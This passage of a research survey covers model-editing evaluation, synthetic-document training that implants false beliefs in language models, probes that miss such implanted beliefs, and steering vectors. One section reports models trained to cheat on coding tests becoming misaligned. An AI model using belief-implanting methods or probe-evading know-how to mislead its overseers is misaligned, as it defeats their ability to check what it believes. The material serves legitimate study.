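| GRACE | 0.983 | 0.012 | 0.999 | 0.018 |

Average success on Llama 2 falls from 96.8% on the usual test to 38.5% on ordinary questions, and across all three models it falls from 95.6% to 38.9%. Harder questions explain little of this drop, because average success also falls on two older benchmarks, from 96% to 44% on ZsRE and from 97% to 56% on CounterFact. The methods score about the same on the usual test, but ROME does far better than GRACE on ordinary questions.

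### What the customary test hides

The two tests differ in four ways, which we can illustrate with one of Yang and colleagues' examples. The question is "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" and the new answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". For simplicity, we treat each word as one token. We also assume that the edit is faulty.

The usual test of an edit repeats the exact prompt used to make it. An ordinary test of a language model puts instructions, such as "Answer the following question", before the question. Suppose the edited model correctly names Röntgen when given only the question, but begins its answer with "Hendrik Lorentz" when the instructions are included. The usual test would miss this error.

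Now suppose the testers add the instructions but keep teacher forcing, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes as a single run over the question and the correct answer together. The model first predicts "Hendrik", which is wrong. It next predicts "Conrad", because the testers supplied "Wilhelm", and after "Wilhelm Conrad" it predicts "Röntgen". Two of its three predictions are right, although on its own it would have written about Lorentz.

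The usual score is the share of tokens that match the target answer, so the model gets 0.67 for naming the wrong physicist. A judge who read the model's freely written answer would give it zero. Yang and colleagues used a second language model as the judge.

The last difference is where the answer ends. In the actual example, the edited model wrote Röntgen's full name and then kept repeating it. The usual test cuts the answer to the length of the correct one, here three words, which removes the repetition. Cutting can also hide a false statement. Another edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", and the test kept only "April 1st".

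Yang and colleagues measured each difference separately on Llama 3, using 3,000 questions from QAEdit. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.908 | 0.998 |
| Add instructions | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.838 | 0.412 |
| Replace teacher forcing with free writing | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.592 | 0.036 |
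| Replace token matching with a judge | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.482 | 0.003 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.108 | 0.000 |

Some final scores are well below those in the main experiment (0.556 against 0.691 for ROME), so the table is a better guide to the relative size of the steps than to absolute success. In their published abstract, Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe problem because it reveals both the content and the length of the correct answer. Length seems to matter more than content, since for ROME the step to free writing lowers the score by 8 points and the step to natural stopping lowers it by 23.

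The size of each step also depends on the order of the steps. Without instructions, ROME loses only 2 points when the model writes freely, because the first word is usually right and there is no error to carry forward. It then loses another 48 points when the answer is no longer cut short.

### Faulty tests and faulty edits

Teacher forcing and token matching are flaws in the test because they credit the model with answers it did not produce. A better test removes this error without changing the edit.

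An edit that stops working when instructions precede the question is itself faulty, and the customary test fails to detect the fault. GRACE is the clearest case. Yang and colleagues attribute its steep fall mainly to wrong material that follows a correct answer, but their controlled results point more to the instructions. With instructions in place, the judge accepted only 0.3% of GRACE's answers, even after they were cut to the right length. GRACE's edits are close to a pure readout-specific artifact, since they change the response to one exact prompt and almost nothing else.

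Failure to stop after the answer is harder to classify. ROME optimizes only the tokens of the answer, so the edit doesn't teach the model what should follow them. But unedited models sometimes run on too, so a fair comparison would apply the same stopping rule to an unedited model that already answers correctly. The text after the answer also matters. Repeating Röntgen's name would be a defect in a product, but it is only a writing problem. Adding a false date would also be a defect, and it could mean the model hasn't learned the fact.

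Some edits fail every test. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in succession, ROME's success rate was 3% to 11% on the customary test, depending on the model, and at most 0.1% on ordinary questions. Across all methods and models, success on ordinary questions averaged 9.3%. FT-M reached 40.5%, and the other methods averaged less than 3%. Yang and colleagues also used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches, retesting the earlier batches after each new one. Success on the first batch started high but dropped sharply, so later edits were damaging earlier ones.

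### How the metric can reorder the methods

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, found that a test that inflates scores can also fail to show which method is best. They compared MEMIT with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and with two methods that leave the weights alone and put new facts in the prompt. One includes every new fact in the current batch, and the other retrieves the four most relevant. The table shows accuracy on CounterFact for GPT-J, edited with 16 facts at a time.

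| Scoring | MEMIT | LoRA | All facts in prompt | Retrieved facts in prompt | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer more probable than old | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.614 |
| Share of answer tokens ranked first | 0.312 | 0.356 | 0.391 | 0.365 | 0.095 |
| Answer appears in 20 tokens of free text | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.200 |

MEMIT is the best of the four methods on the first score, the worst on the second, and third on the last. It ranks the same on the smaller GPT2-XL. The first score, which is the benchmark's own, is close to the quantity that MEMIT optimizes. This can't fully explain MEMIT's lead, because LoRA also trains on the new answer and comes last on that score. CounterFact includes questions about other subjects whose answers should stay the same, and MEMIT disturbed the model's general abilities less than the other methods did, so some of its lead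 may come from leaving those answers unchanged.

The unedited model scores 0.614 on the first measure and 0.095 on the second, so the same score on both after an edit can represent very different changes.

Scoring free text can also give credit to wrong answers. Pohl and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the expected words anywhere. One model had to complete "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" with "Rome". It wrote about the Italian Parliament and was marked correct because it later added that De Gasperi was born in Rome. The researchers checked 200 examples by hand and found that such false matches became more common once answers exceeded about 30 tokens. When a language model with 32 billion weights scored the answers, it agreed with human raters slightly more often than word matching did.

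### Limits of small weight changes

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* that least-squares edits cannot, in general, change a target fact without also affecting unrelated activations. This interference accumulates with each edit, but the usual tests of a single edit can miss it. Gu and colleagues detect it by varying the prompts and measuring how much the model's uncertainty has increased.

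Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation, which builds on the uneven natural variation of activations discussed in the previous section. They measure an edit's effect in direction k relative to the variation there:

R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k

Here c_k is the shift that the edit causes in direction k, and σ_k/√n is the typical size of the activation in that direction across n inputs. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest σ is about 40 million times the smallest, so the same shift has a far larger R_k in the weakest direction than in the strongest.

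A large R_k does not prove that anything important has changed, because the model may make little use of a weak direction. Ren and colleagues checked whether larger distortions went with worse editing performance as edits accumulated. The correlation between distortion and success on the edited facts was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even the strong correlations are limited evidence that distortion causes failure, since both could grow with the number of edits. Ren and colleagues describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

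Their experiments confirm that editing methods look worse when the model answers freely. AlphaEdit was the most stable of the weight-editing methods under successive edits, yet it succeeded on only 69% of edited facts in Llama 3.1 and 56% of paraphrases. A method that retrieves the new fact and puts it in the prompt did better than every weight-editing method. The gap was wider on a model trained to reason at length before it answers, where retrieval succeeded on 90% of facts after successive edits and AlphaEdit on 46%. After some edits, this model predicted the right next token but then returned to the old fact in its reasoning.

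AlphaEdit's protection of existing knowledge also has limits. Fang and colleagues tested the method with up to 3,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan found that it remained stable up to that number but deteriorated after about 5,000. Its advantage was also inconsistent across newer model families.

### Fine-tuning on all the facts together

Some of these failures come from how researchers train the edits, and changing the procedure can fix them. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the *Mirage* paper, examines why fine-tuning had a poor reputation as an editing method. Earlier studies usually trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved to the next without returning to earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning instead passes through the whole set of facts several times.

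Changing only this order, with updates still based on one fact at a time, raised FT-M's success on ZsRE from 75% to 99.7% in Llama 3 and from 41% to 100% in Mistral. The success of AdaLoRA, another fine-tuning method, rose from 4% to 91% in Llama 3. The models generated these answers freely, without teacher forcing. A method that trains only the last token of each answer stayed below 1% in either order, so success also depends heavily on which readout the training optimizes.

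The researchers then averaged the gradient over a small batch of facts before each update, as ordinary fine-tuning does. This mainly protected the model's general abilities, but somewhat reduced its performance on paraphrases. They also searched for the best part of each model to train. Nearly any layer could learn the edited facts, so success on the edited prompt is weak evidence that a method has found where a model stores them. After 3,000 edits, the resulting method succeeded on about 99% or more of edited facts across all three benchmarks and models, on average 34 points more than the best alternative. It reached 99.8% after 100,000 edits to a model with 72 billion weights.

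Successive edits therefore fail in large part because each fact is over-optimized in turn. It is less clear how much over-optimization contributes to the gap for single edits, where no later fact can overwrite the first. In the *Mirage* experiments, FT-M fell from 1.000 to 0.560 on Llama 3 after one edit. Larger batches are not enough on their own, because FT-M got worse in those experiments as the batch size increased.

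Even the improved fine-tuning method is still sensitive to context. On CounterFact, it succeeded on 99.7% of edited prompts in every model, but when irrelevant text preceded the prompt, success fell to 40% in Mistral, 33% in Llama 3 and 12% in Qwen. MEMIT and AlphaEdit include random text like this when they optimize an edit, and adding it to the fine-tuning data substantially improved the results.

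## Editing a fact: whether the model uses it and stands by it

A model that has learned a fact can state it when asked, pick it out of a list, stick to it when nearby text mentions an older answer, draw conclusions from it and defend it in an argument. Weight edits tend to do worse on these tests the less the test resembles the edited prompt. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of documents written as if the new fact were true works much better, although the model can still abandon beliefs implanted this way.

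### Choosing the new answer from a list

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, tested whether edited models that write the new answer also choose it over the old one. They collected questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered wrongly, and kept 1,000 on which it repeated its answer after reading a supporting passage drawn from its own memory. For example, the model said that "Aubert" discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, but the discoverer was John Russell Hind. They then inserted the correct answers with AlphaEdit and two newer editors. RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to work out weight changes, and UltraEdit computes them without training.

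The selection test gives the model the question with its old answer as option A and the new one as option B, and the model replies with a letter. Some versions add "I am uncertain" as option C. Gu and colleagues call it surface compliance when an edited model writes the new answer but does not select it. In their example, the model writes the new answer, "DC Universe", but selects the old one, "New Gods".

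| Editor | Writes the new answer | Selects the new answer | Average log-probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.7% | – |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 14.40 |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 8.17 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 2.95 |

AlphaEdit largely passes, but the other two editors changed what the model writes far more than what it selects. If we treat the written answer as the trained readout, the transfer ratio is 0.76 for AlphaEdit, 0.15 for RLEdit and 0.09 for UltraEdit. However, AlphaEdit also disturbed unrelated answers the most, and the model's scores on general benchmarks fell as edits accumulated. When Gu and colleagues overwrote AlphaEdit's new answers with false ones and then restored the new ones, the selection rate recovered only to 56.8%.

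The last column of the table compares the probabilities of the two answers in the edited model:

margin = log Pr(new answer | question) − log Pr(old answer | question)

With natural logarithms, RLEdit's margin of 8.17 means the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as probable as the old one. The model still selected it on only 42% of questions, so making an answer much more probable does not guarantee that the model will choose it.

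Multiple choice has its own biases, however, so the written answer isn't necessarily the misleading one. In the template that Gu and colleagues print, the old answer is always option A, so a model biased toward A would seem to have kept its old belief. Swapping the options changed the unedited model's selection rate by only one or two points, but Gu and colleagues report no such check for the edited models. Adding the "uncertain" option raised the rate at which the unedited model selected the new answer by 9 to 13 points, more than RLEdit's entire gain of 8 points. The unedited model also selected the new answer on a third of the questions, even though they had been chosen because it consistently gave the old one, so its written and selected answers evidently disagreed quite often before editing.

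These biases cannot explain the whole gap, because AlphaEdit gained 46 points on the same questions in the same format. RLEdit and UltraEdit clearly failed to produce a change that appears in both readouts. The selection test alone does not show which readout better reflects what the model believes. A task in which the model needs the fact but is not asked for it would be more informative.

### Text that brings the old answer back

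A list of options also shows the model its old answer. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that mentioning the old answer can be enough to make an edited model return to it, which they call superficial editing. In their example, an edit changes the model's answer for the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and the model completes "The President of the United States is" correctly. If the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first, the model returns to Biden.

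Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of added text: a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question like the one about Biden. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct reverted to the old answer on facts from CounterFact. Without the added text, all four methods succeeded on 100% of these edits.

| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
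| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |

Xie and colleagues built this test set by filtering for cases that showed the effect, so the rates do not measure how often edits fail in general. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) used a broader test, which places sentences about related things before the edited prompt. Most edits still succeeded when these sentences concerned the old answer, though fewer than when they concerned the new one. The success rates were 88.6% and 94.2% respectively for AlphaEdit, and 73.6% and 77.8% for MEMIT.

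A passage that argues for the old answer damages the edit much more than one that only mentions it. When Gu and colleagues added a passage supporting the old answer, the rate at which the model edited with AlphaEdit selected the new answer fell from 79.4% to 5.9%. Some of this drop is reasonable, since the model had been instructed to use the information provided. But the unedited model selected the new answer 14.0% of the time after reading the same kind of passage, so the edited model ended up closer to the old answer than the unedited one.

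To find out what happens inside the model, Xie and colleagues ran edited models on the plain prompt and on the prompt with added text, then copied one activation at a time from the second run into the first and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an intermediate activation to see which words it would make most likely. These experiments point to two causes.

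The first cause is at the last token of the subject's name, where ROME and its successors make their edits. In the early layers, the added text weakens the signal for the new answer at this position. The old answer gains little there and still ranks behind the new one. The second cause is in later layers, in some of the attention heads, which carry information between token positions. These heads bring the old answer to the end of the prompt, where it becomes more probable than the new one. Xie and colleagues traced the old answer to particular directions in the heads' weights. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit only feed-forward blocks, so they don't change those weights.

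On this account, an edit adds a strong competitor to the old fact without erasing it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. After a ROME edit, the original answer was still among the model's ten most probable next tokens in 46% of cases.

### Facts that follow from the edit

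When one fact changes, others usually change too. The benchmark RippleEdits tests whether an edited model updates those other facts and keeps the ones that should stay the same. The table illustrates the benchmark's six categories with an invented edit that gives the composer Lind a new sibling, the painter Holm. It also shows the scores that Park and colleagues measured on 100 edits about well-known subjects.

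| Category | Example question | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other names for the subject | Who is the sibling of (Lind's stage name)? | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Logical consequences | Who is Holm's sibling? | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Composition, edited fact first | What is the profession of Lind's sibling? | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Composition, edited fact second | Who is the sibling of the composer of *Winter Suite*? | 0.00 | 0.00 |
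| Other correct answers preserved | Who are Lind's other siblings? | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Other facts about the subject | Where was Lind born? | 0.60 | 0.22 |

AlphaEdit's edits carry over perfectly to other names for the subject, but mostly fail to carry over to logical consequences. A test that only rephrased the question would miss these failures. The scores of exactly zero or one should be read with some caution, because 100 edits may yield few questions in a given category. The results also don't show how well the unedited model answers similar questions about facts it already knows. If it rarely infers that Holm's sibling is Lind from the fact that Lind's sibling is Holm, then the edit did not cause all of the failures.

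He and colleagues studied why two-step questions are so difficult after a ROME edit. One of their example questions is which country contains the world's tallest building. If an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, the answer should become France, and the edited fact is the first step. If an edit instead moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the answer should become Spain, and the edited fact is the second step. They tested 240 questions of the first kind and 359 of the second, using a prompt that encouraged GPT-J to answer without writing out its reasoning.

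With the edit in layer 5 and the edited fact as the first step, the model answered separate questions about the two steps correctly 92.5% and 90.8% of the time. If it had combined these answers, and errors on the two steps were independent, it would have answered about 84% of the two-step questions correctly, but it answered only 28.3% correctly. With the edited fact as the second step, the same calculation gives about 60%, but the model answered only 3.9% correctly. He and colleagues identify three reasons for these gaps.

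One reason is the order of the computation. When a model answers directly, it tends to identify the intermediate subject, here the Burj Khalifa, in its early layers and look up the country in later ones. The question never names the Burj Khalifa, so the model may not have formed a representation of the building by layer 5. The edited weights need that representation as their key, so the edit has no effect if the representation forms after that layer.

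Editing a later layer raised accuracy on second-step edits only to 10.0% at layer 20, although it should solve this problem. Later edits are more sensitive to wording, apparently because the subject's key varies more with the phrasing. He and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between a subject's keys in an original prompt and a paraphrase fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. The edited fact was also much harder to retrieve after a late edit, even without a second step.

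The third reason is that the edit can be too strong. The edited model may reply "Eiffel Tower", the answer to the first step, when asked for the country. He and colleagues removed this answer from the model's predictions and counted how many more questions it then got right. By this measure, the first-step answer blocked 30% of otherwise correct answers after an edit at layer 5, compared with 3% in the unedited model.

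They then wrote the same fact into several layers at once, so that at least one copy would be in the right place.

| Layers edited | Two-step accuracy, edited fact first | Two-step accuracy, edited fact second | Facts about similar subjects preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

Six copies helped a lot when the edited fact was the second step, but they damaged most facts about similar subjects and made the model's text much more repetitive. These results come from one fairly old model. A model that writes out its reasoning might do better, because once it has written "Burj Khalifa", the name can trigger the edit. But the reasoning model in Ren and colleagues' experiments sometimes returned to the old fact while it reasoned.

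### Training on documents that assume the fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ask in *Believe It or Not* how deeply a model believes an implanted fact. They define belief depth by three properties: the model uses the fact in related tasks (generality), keeps to it under scrutiny and challenge (robustness), and represents it in its activations the same way it represents genuine knowledge.

Researchers implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some were plausible recent events, and others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, they compared three methods: the best of 20 persuasive system prompts, AlphaEdit, and synthetic document fine-tuning.

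Synthetic document fine-tuning starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false fact is true. A language model proposes kinds of documents that world might contain, such as textbooks and news articles, and then specific ideas for each kind. It writes the documents and revises them once. Slocum and colleagues produced 40,000 documents per fact, averaging about 500 tokens, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then trained the model being edited to predict this text, as in its original training. A short tag before each synthetic document, which the model did not have to predict, helped keep the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations.

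The training objective doesn't include answering questions about the fact or defending it, so all the tests below measure behavior that wasn't directly trained. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test generality, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A second language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and skipped ambiguous responses.

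Prompting and document training both did well on these tasks, except on absurd facts, while AlphaEdit did poorly. Document training probably did well because its documents were varied. This variety greatly improved indirect uses of a fact but made little difference to answers to direct questions.

The difference between the methods grew when the models were challenged. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told the model in the prompt that someone had just trained it on something false, and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the fact over four turns of conversation. The prompted models often gave up the false fact, but the document-trained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the researchers found almost no relationship between belief in the false fact and the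 length of the reasoning, which ran up to about 1,200 tokens.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit because the method links a subject to an object in a single sentence, while these facts came with a supporting story. Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into single-sentence edits, some of them awkward, such as one giving the margin by which a Kansas amendment passed. Using more rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve the results. The results are good evidence that AlphaEdit cannot implant a complicated story, but weaker evidence about how it handles a single simple fact.

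### What a probe and a direct question can miss

The methods ranked differently on the third property, internal representation. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones, using questions unrelated to the implanted facts. For both prompting and document training, the probe usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. Someone who relied on this probe alone would have concluded that prompting works about as well as document training, even though prompted beliefs collapsed when challenged.

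Direct questions can mislead in the same way. As a control, Slocum and colleagues told an untrained model to pretend that a false fact was true. It scored well on both open questions and multiple choice, so agreement between the two measures did not distinguish pretending from believing. Its score dropped when the prompt also asked it to scrutinize its own reasoning.

They then made the probe harder to fool. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts that they had not implanted, and trained a new probe to tell true from false on all of these topics except one, which they used as the test. This probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the facts implanted by training on documents that concerned events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. A detectable difference does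 not prove that the model disbelieves the implanted facts, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words that express surprise, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style.

The absurd facts show most clearly that whether a model shows an implanted belief can depend on the test. A model trained on documents about inverse-cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false.

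This split is hard to interpret because the model might be playing a role when it solves the problems, or its beliefs might vary with context. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that document training does not remove either possibility, and that checking whether the training worked is much the same problem as finding out what any model believes.

### Beliefs supplied in the prompt, and beliefs that face further training

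Document training requires a new training run for each set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, to believe any fact placed in a special field of its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in that field before each document, and tested it on new facts. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

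These beliefs were weaker than those from a separate training run for each fact, especially when the user challenged them. Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised the belief rate on several tests, but it also trained the behavior that their main measure of belief relies on, which they warn makes the results harder to trust. They also used a refined version of the logit lens to look for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's middle layers. These words were about as rare for a false fact in the special field as for a true one, which is some evidence that the model was not internally representing the fact as false.

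Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns later. Learning to cheat on coding tests can cause emergent misalignment, but a training prompt that describes the cheating as acceptable can prevent this. They hoped that implanting the idea in advance would give the same protection, so they trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests.

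The model seemed to hold the implanted belief. It expressed the belief when asked directly, applied it in related tasks, defended it in debate and judged its own cheating more favorably. Jose and Stastny then trained the model on coding problems with incorrect tests, and it learned to cheat. It became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, while those models scored 0.25 to 0.36. The prompt did prevent the misalignment in models trained without the documents.

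Jose and Stastny suggest that document training can create a new association more easily than it can override an old one. In a second experiment, their documents linked cheating to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, a link that the original model did not seem to have. After the model learned to cheat, it gave more answers that showed this preference. The explanation is tentative because the two experiments differ in other ways, and both used a single model and a single set of coding problems. It is also possible that the model really believed that cheating was acceptable, but that this belief was not enough to break the link between cheating and other bad behavior.

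## Steering with a vector: the intended meaning or the answer format

Researchers often build steering vectors from quiz questions. A quiz answer has both a meaning and a format, such as the letter B, and the vector can capture either. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the two by building a vector and then changing which letter stood for which answer. On their main task, most of the vector's effect stayed with the letters rather than the meanings.

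### Two ways to build a vector

Written as a formula, the usual averaging method is

v = average over i of (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

Here h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are the activations on matching examples with and without the desired behavior. The choice of examples and token position ties the vector to a particular readout, even though the method optimizes no objective. In contrastive activation addition, a common version of this method, each example is a question with lettered options. Tan and colleagues recorded the activation at the token for the chosen letter.

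If the answer expressing doubt is always option B, each difference has a part due to doubt, a part due to B rather than A, and a part specific to the question. Averaging over many questions shrinks only the last part. If researchers assign the letters at random, the sign of the letter part varies between questions, so averaging mostly cancels it too.

Free text has no answer letters, but no single token in it represents the behavior. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) considers recording the activation just before the reply starts, at its last token, or as an average over all its tokens. An activation from before the reply can reflect only what the model is about to do, whereas the activation at the last token can reflect everything the model wrote.

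The other method finds the vector by gradient descent:

v = the vector that minimizes the average over i of [−log Pr(a_i | x_i, v)]

Here a_i is the desired answer to prompt x_i, and the trained readout is the teacher-forced probability of a_i under steering. When a_i is a single letter, the training objective rewards only changes to the choice of letter.

Steering with an averaged vector can also be optimized for one measure, because researchers still have to choose a layer and a strength. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tried every layer and kept the one where steering most changed the probabilities of two answer options, so the intervention was optimized for multiple choice.

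### Reassigning the labels

Gao and colleagues mainly used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviors as taboo, normal or expected in a given context. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. Their prompt described a situation, listed the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and ended with "Answer:". They recorded activations at the last position of the prompt and subtracted the average for one label from the average for another. This gave three vectors for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights: from taboo to normal, from taboo to expected, and from normal to expected.

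They then froze the vectors and reassigned the letters on new questions. Consider the vector from taboo to expected, and suppose that A now stands for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. A vector that follows the meaning should raise A relative to B. A vector that follows the label index, which is the place the label had in the original list, should raise C relative to A. If Δs is the change that steering causes in the log-probability of a letter, the two effects are

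meaning effect = Δs(A) − Δs(B)

index effect = Δs(C) − Δs(A)

With the original labels, both formulas become Δs(C) − Δs(A), so a test that keeps those labels can't separate the two effects. The table shows averages over the four models and three vectors, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Index effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
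| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The index effect stays between 3.0 and 4.1 under every new assignment, while the meaning effect ranges from −0.97 to 2.18. An index effect of 3 means that steering multiplied the odds of the old target letter over the old source letter by about 20, even though those letters now had different meanings.

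We can use the table to estimate how much of the original gain came from the letter and how much from the meaning. Suppose that steering combines a push toward the old letter with a push toward the current meaning, and that each push raises its target as much as it lowers its source, without changing the third option. When the new assignment swaps only two labels, the pushes don't interfere on average over the three vectors, so the three swaps give direct estimates of about 3.6 for the letter and 0.9 for the meaning. When all three labels move, each push should reduce the other effect by half its own size, which predicts an index effect of 3.2 and a meaning effect of −0.9. The observed averages are 3.0 and −0.65. The two pushes also add up to 4.5, close to the original gain of 4.63, so about four-fifths of that gain seems to have been a push toward a letter.

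Without steering, the models chose the right label on about half of the questions, compared with a third by chance, and they stayed above chance under every assignment. They might have misunderstood the new labels on some questions. But Gao and colleagues also repeated a broader version of the test on 309 pairs of contexts that models had answered correctly under all six assignments, and the index effect was still larger than the meaning effect.

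That broader version also changed the order of the options and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect followed the label's index more than its position on the page in all four models, but it weakened considerably with new symbols. In Mistral, the index effect fell from 4.7 with A, B and C to 1.0 with X, Y and Z and 0.3 with digits, so much of it depended on the original letters.

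### The part of the vector that moves the letters

Gao and colleagues computed gradients on training prompts to find the part of the vector responsible. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation before the answer most changes the difference between two letters' scores. In the earlier linear model, this direction would be w_1, the weights of the trained readout. In a real model it varies between prompts, so they used singular value decomposition, which finds the few directions that best account for a set of vectors. They kept enough directions to capture at least 90% of the squared length of the gradients on separate prompts. This took 4 to 16 of the several thousand directions, depending on the model.

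They then split each steering vector into the part that lay in these directions and the remainder at right angles to them. Steering with the first part alone retained 96.3% of the index effect, although that part had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length. The remainder, with 84.6% of the squared length, retained 1.0%.

Some concentration was inevitable, since Gao and colleagues chose the directions for their influence on the letters. The large share of the averaged vector in those directions is more surprising, because a random vector would have less than half a percent of its squared length there. When they removed the letter part, the remainder had almost no effect on the meaning, even after they lengthened it to match the original vector.

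Building the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the options, reduced the index effect by 98% but did not increase the meaning effect. Changing the depth was more useful. With vectors of equal length, the meaning effect was about twice the index effect halfway through the network, but close to zero three-quarters of the way through, where the index effect was largest.

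### Where the meaning won

On Social Chemistry 101, where models judge actions as bad, ok or good, the average meaning effect was larger than the index effect under all five new assignments. Gao and colleagues steered three of the four models at earlier layers here than on NormBank, so depth may explain part of the difference. Unlike the NormBank examples, the actions also did not come in pairs with matching contexts.

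The task in the third dataset, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Under every new assignment, the index effect was larger than the meaning effect in Gemma, Llama and Mistral, and smaller in Qwen. The meaning effect was also larger in Qwen on the broader NormBank test. Accuracy with the new labels does not explain this difference between models, because Gemma was about as accurate as Qwen on some MNLI assignments but was the most strongly biased toward the index.

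How researchers build the vector can also change the result. Gao and colleagues built a vector under each of the six assignments, averaged the six and restored the original length. Averaging reduced the index effect relative to the meaning effect in every model, and the meaning effect became the larger of the two in Llama and Gemma. The gain on the original quiz fell from 4.62 to 1.26, so a comparison on that quiz alone would have favored the unaveraged vector. But the gain when models answered with the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" rose from 2.85 to 3.91.

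Even the balanced vector pushed answers toward a label in every context, and the models became no better at identifying which of two contexts made a behavior more acceptable.

Balancing the letters does not remove every format effect either. Tan and colleagues assigned letters at random when they tested vectors for 40 behaviors in 2024, but steering still worked better when the desired answer had a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No". The favored letter differed between behaviors. For several behaviors, steering moved the model away from the desired answer on almost half of the questions. The preference for a letter explained only some of these reversals, which an average over questions can hide.

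### Multiple choice and free text

Gao and colleagues also tested published vectors for hallucination (making things up), refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on two Llama 2 chat models. They had three language models grade free-text replies from 0 to 10 and used the median grade. People also graded 180 of the replies, and their grades correlated with the models' grades at 0.93. The table shows how each readout changed when the researchers steered toward more of the behavior.

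| Behavior | Model size | Multiple choice (log-probability) | Free text (0–10 grade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13 billion | 3.81 | 2.72 |
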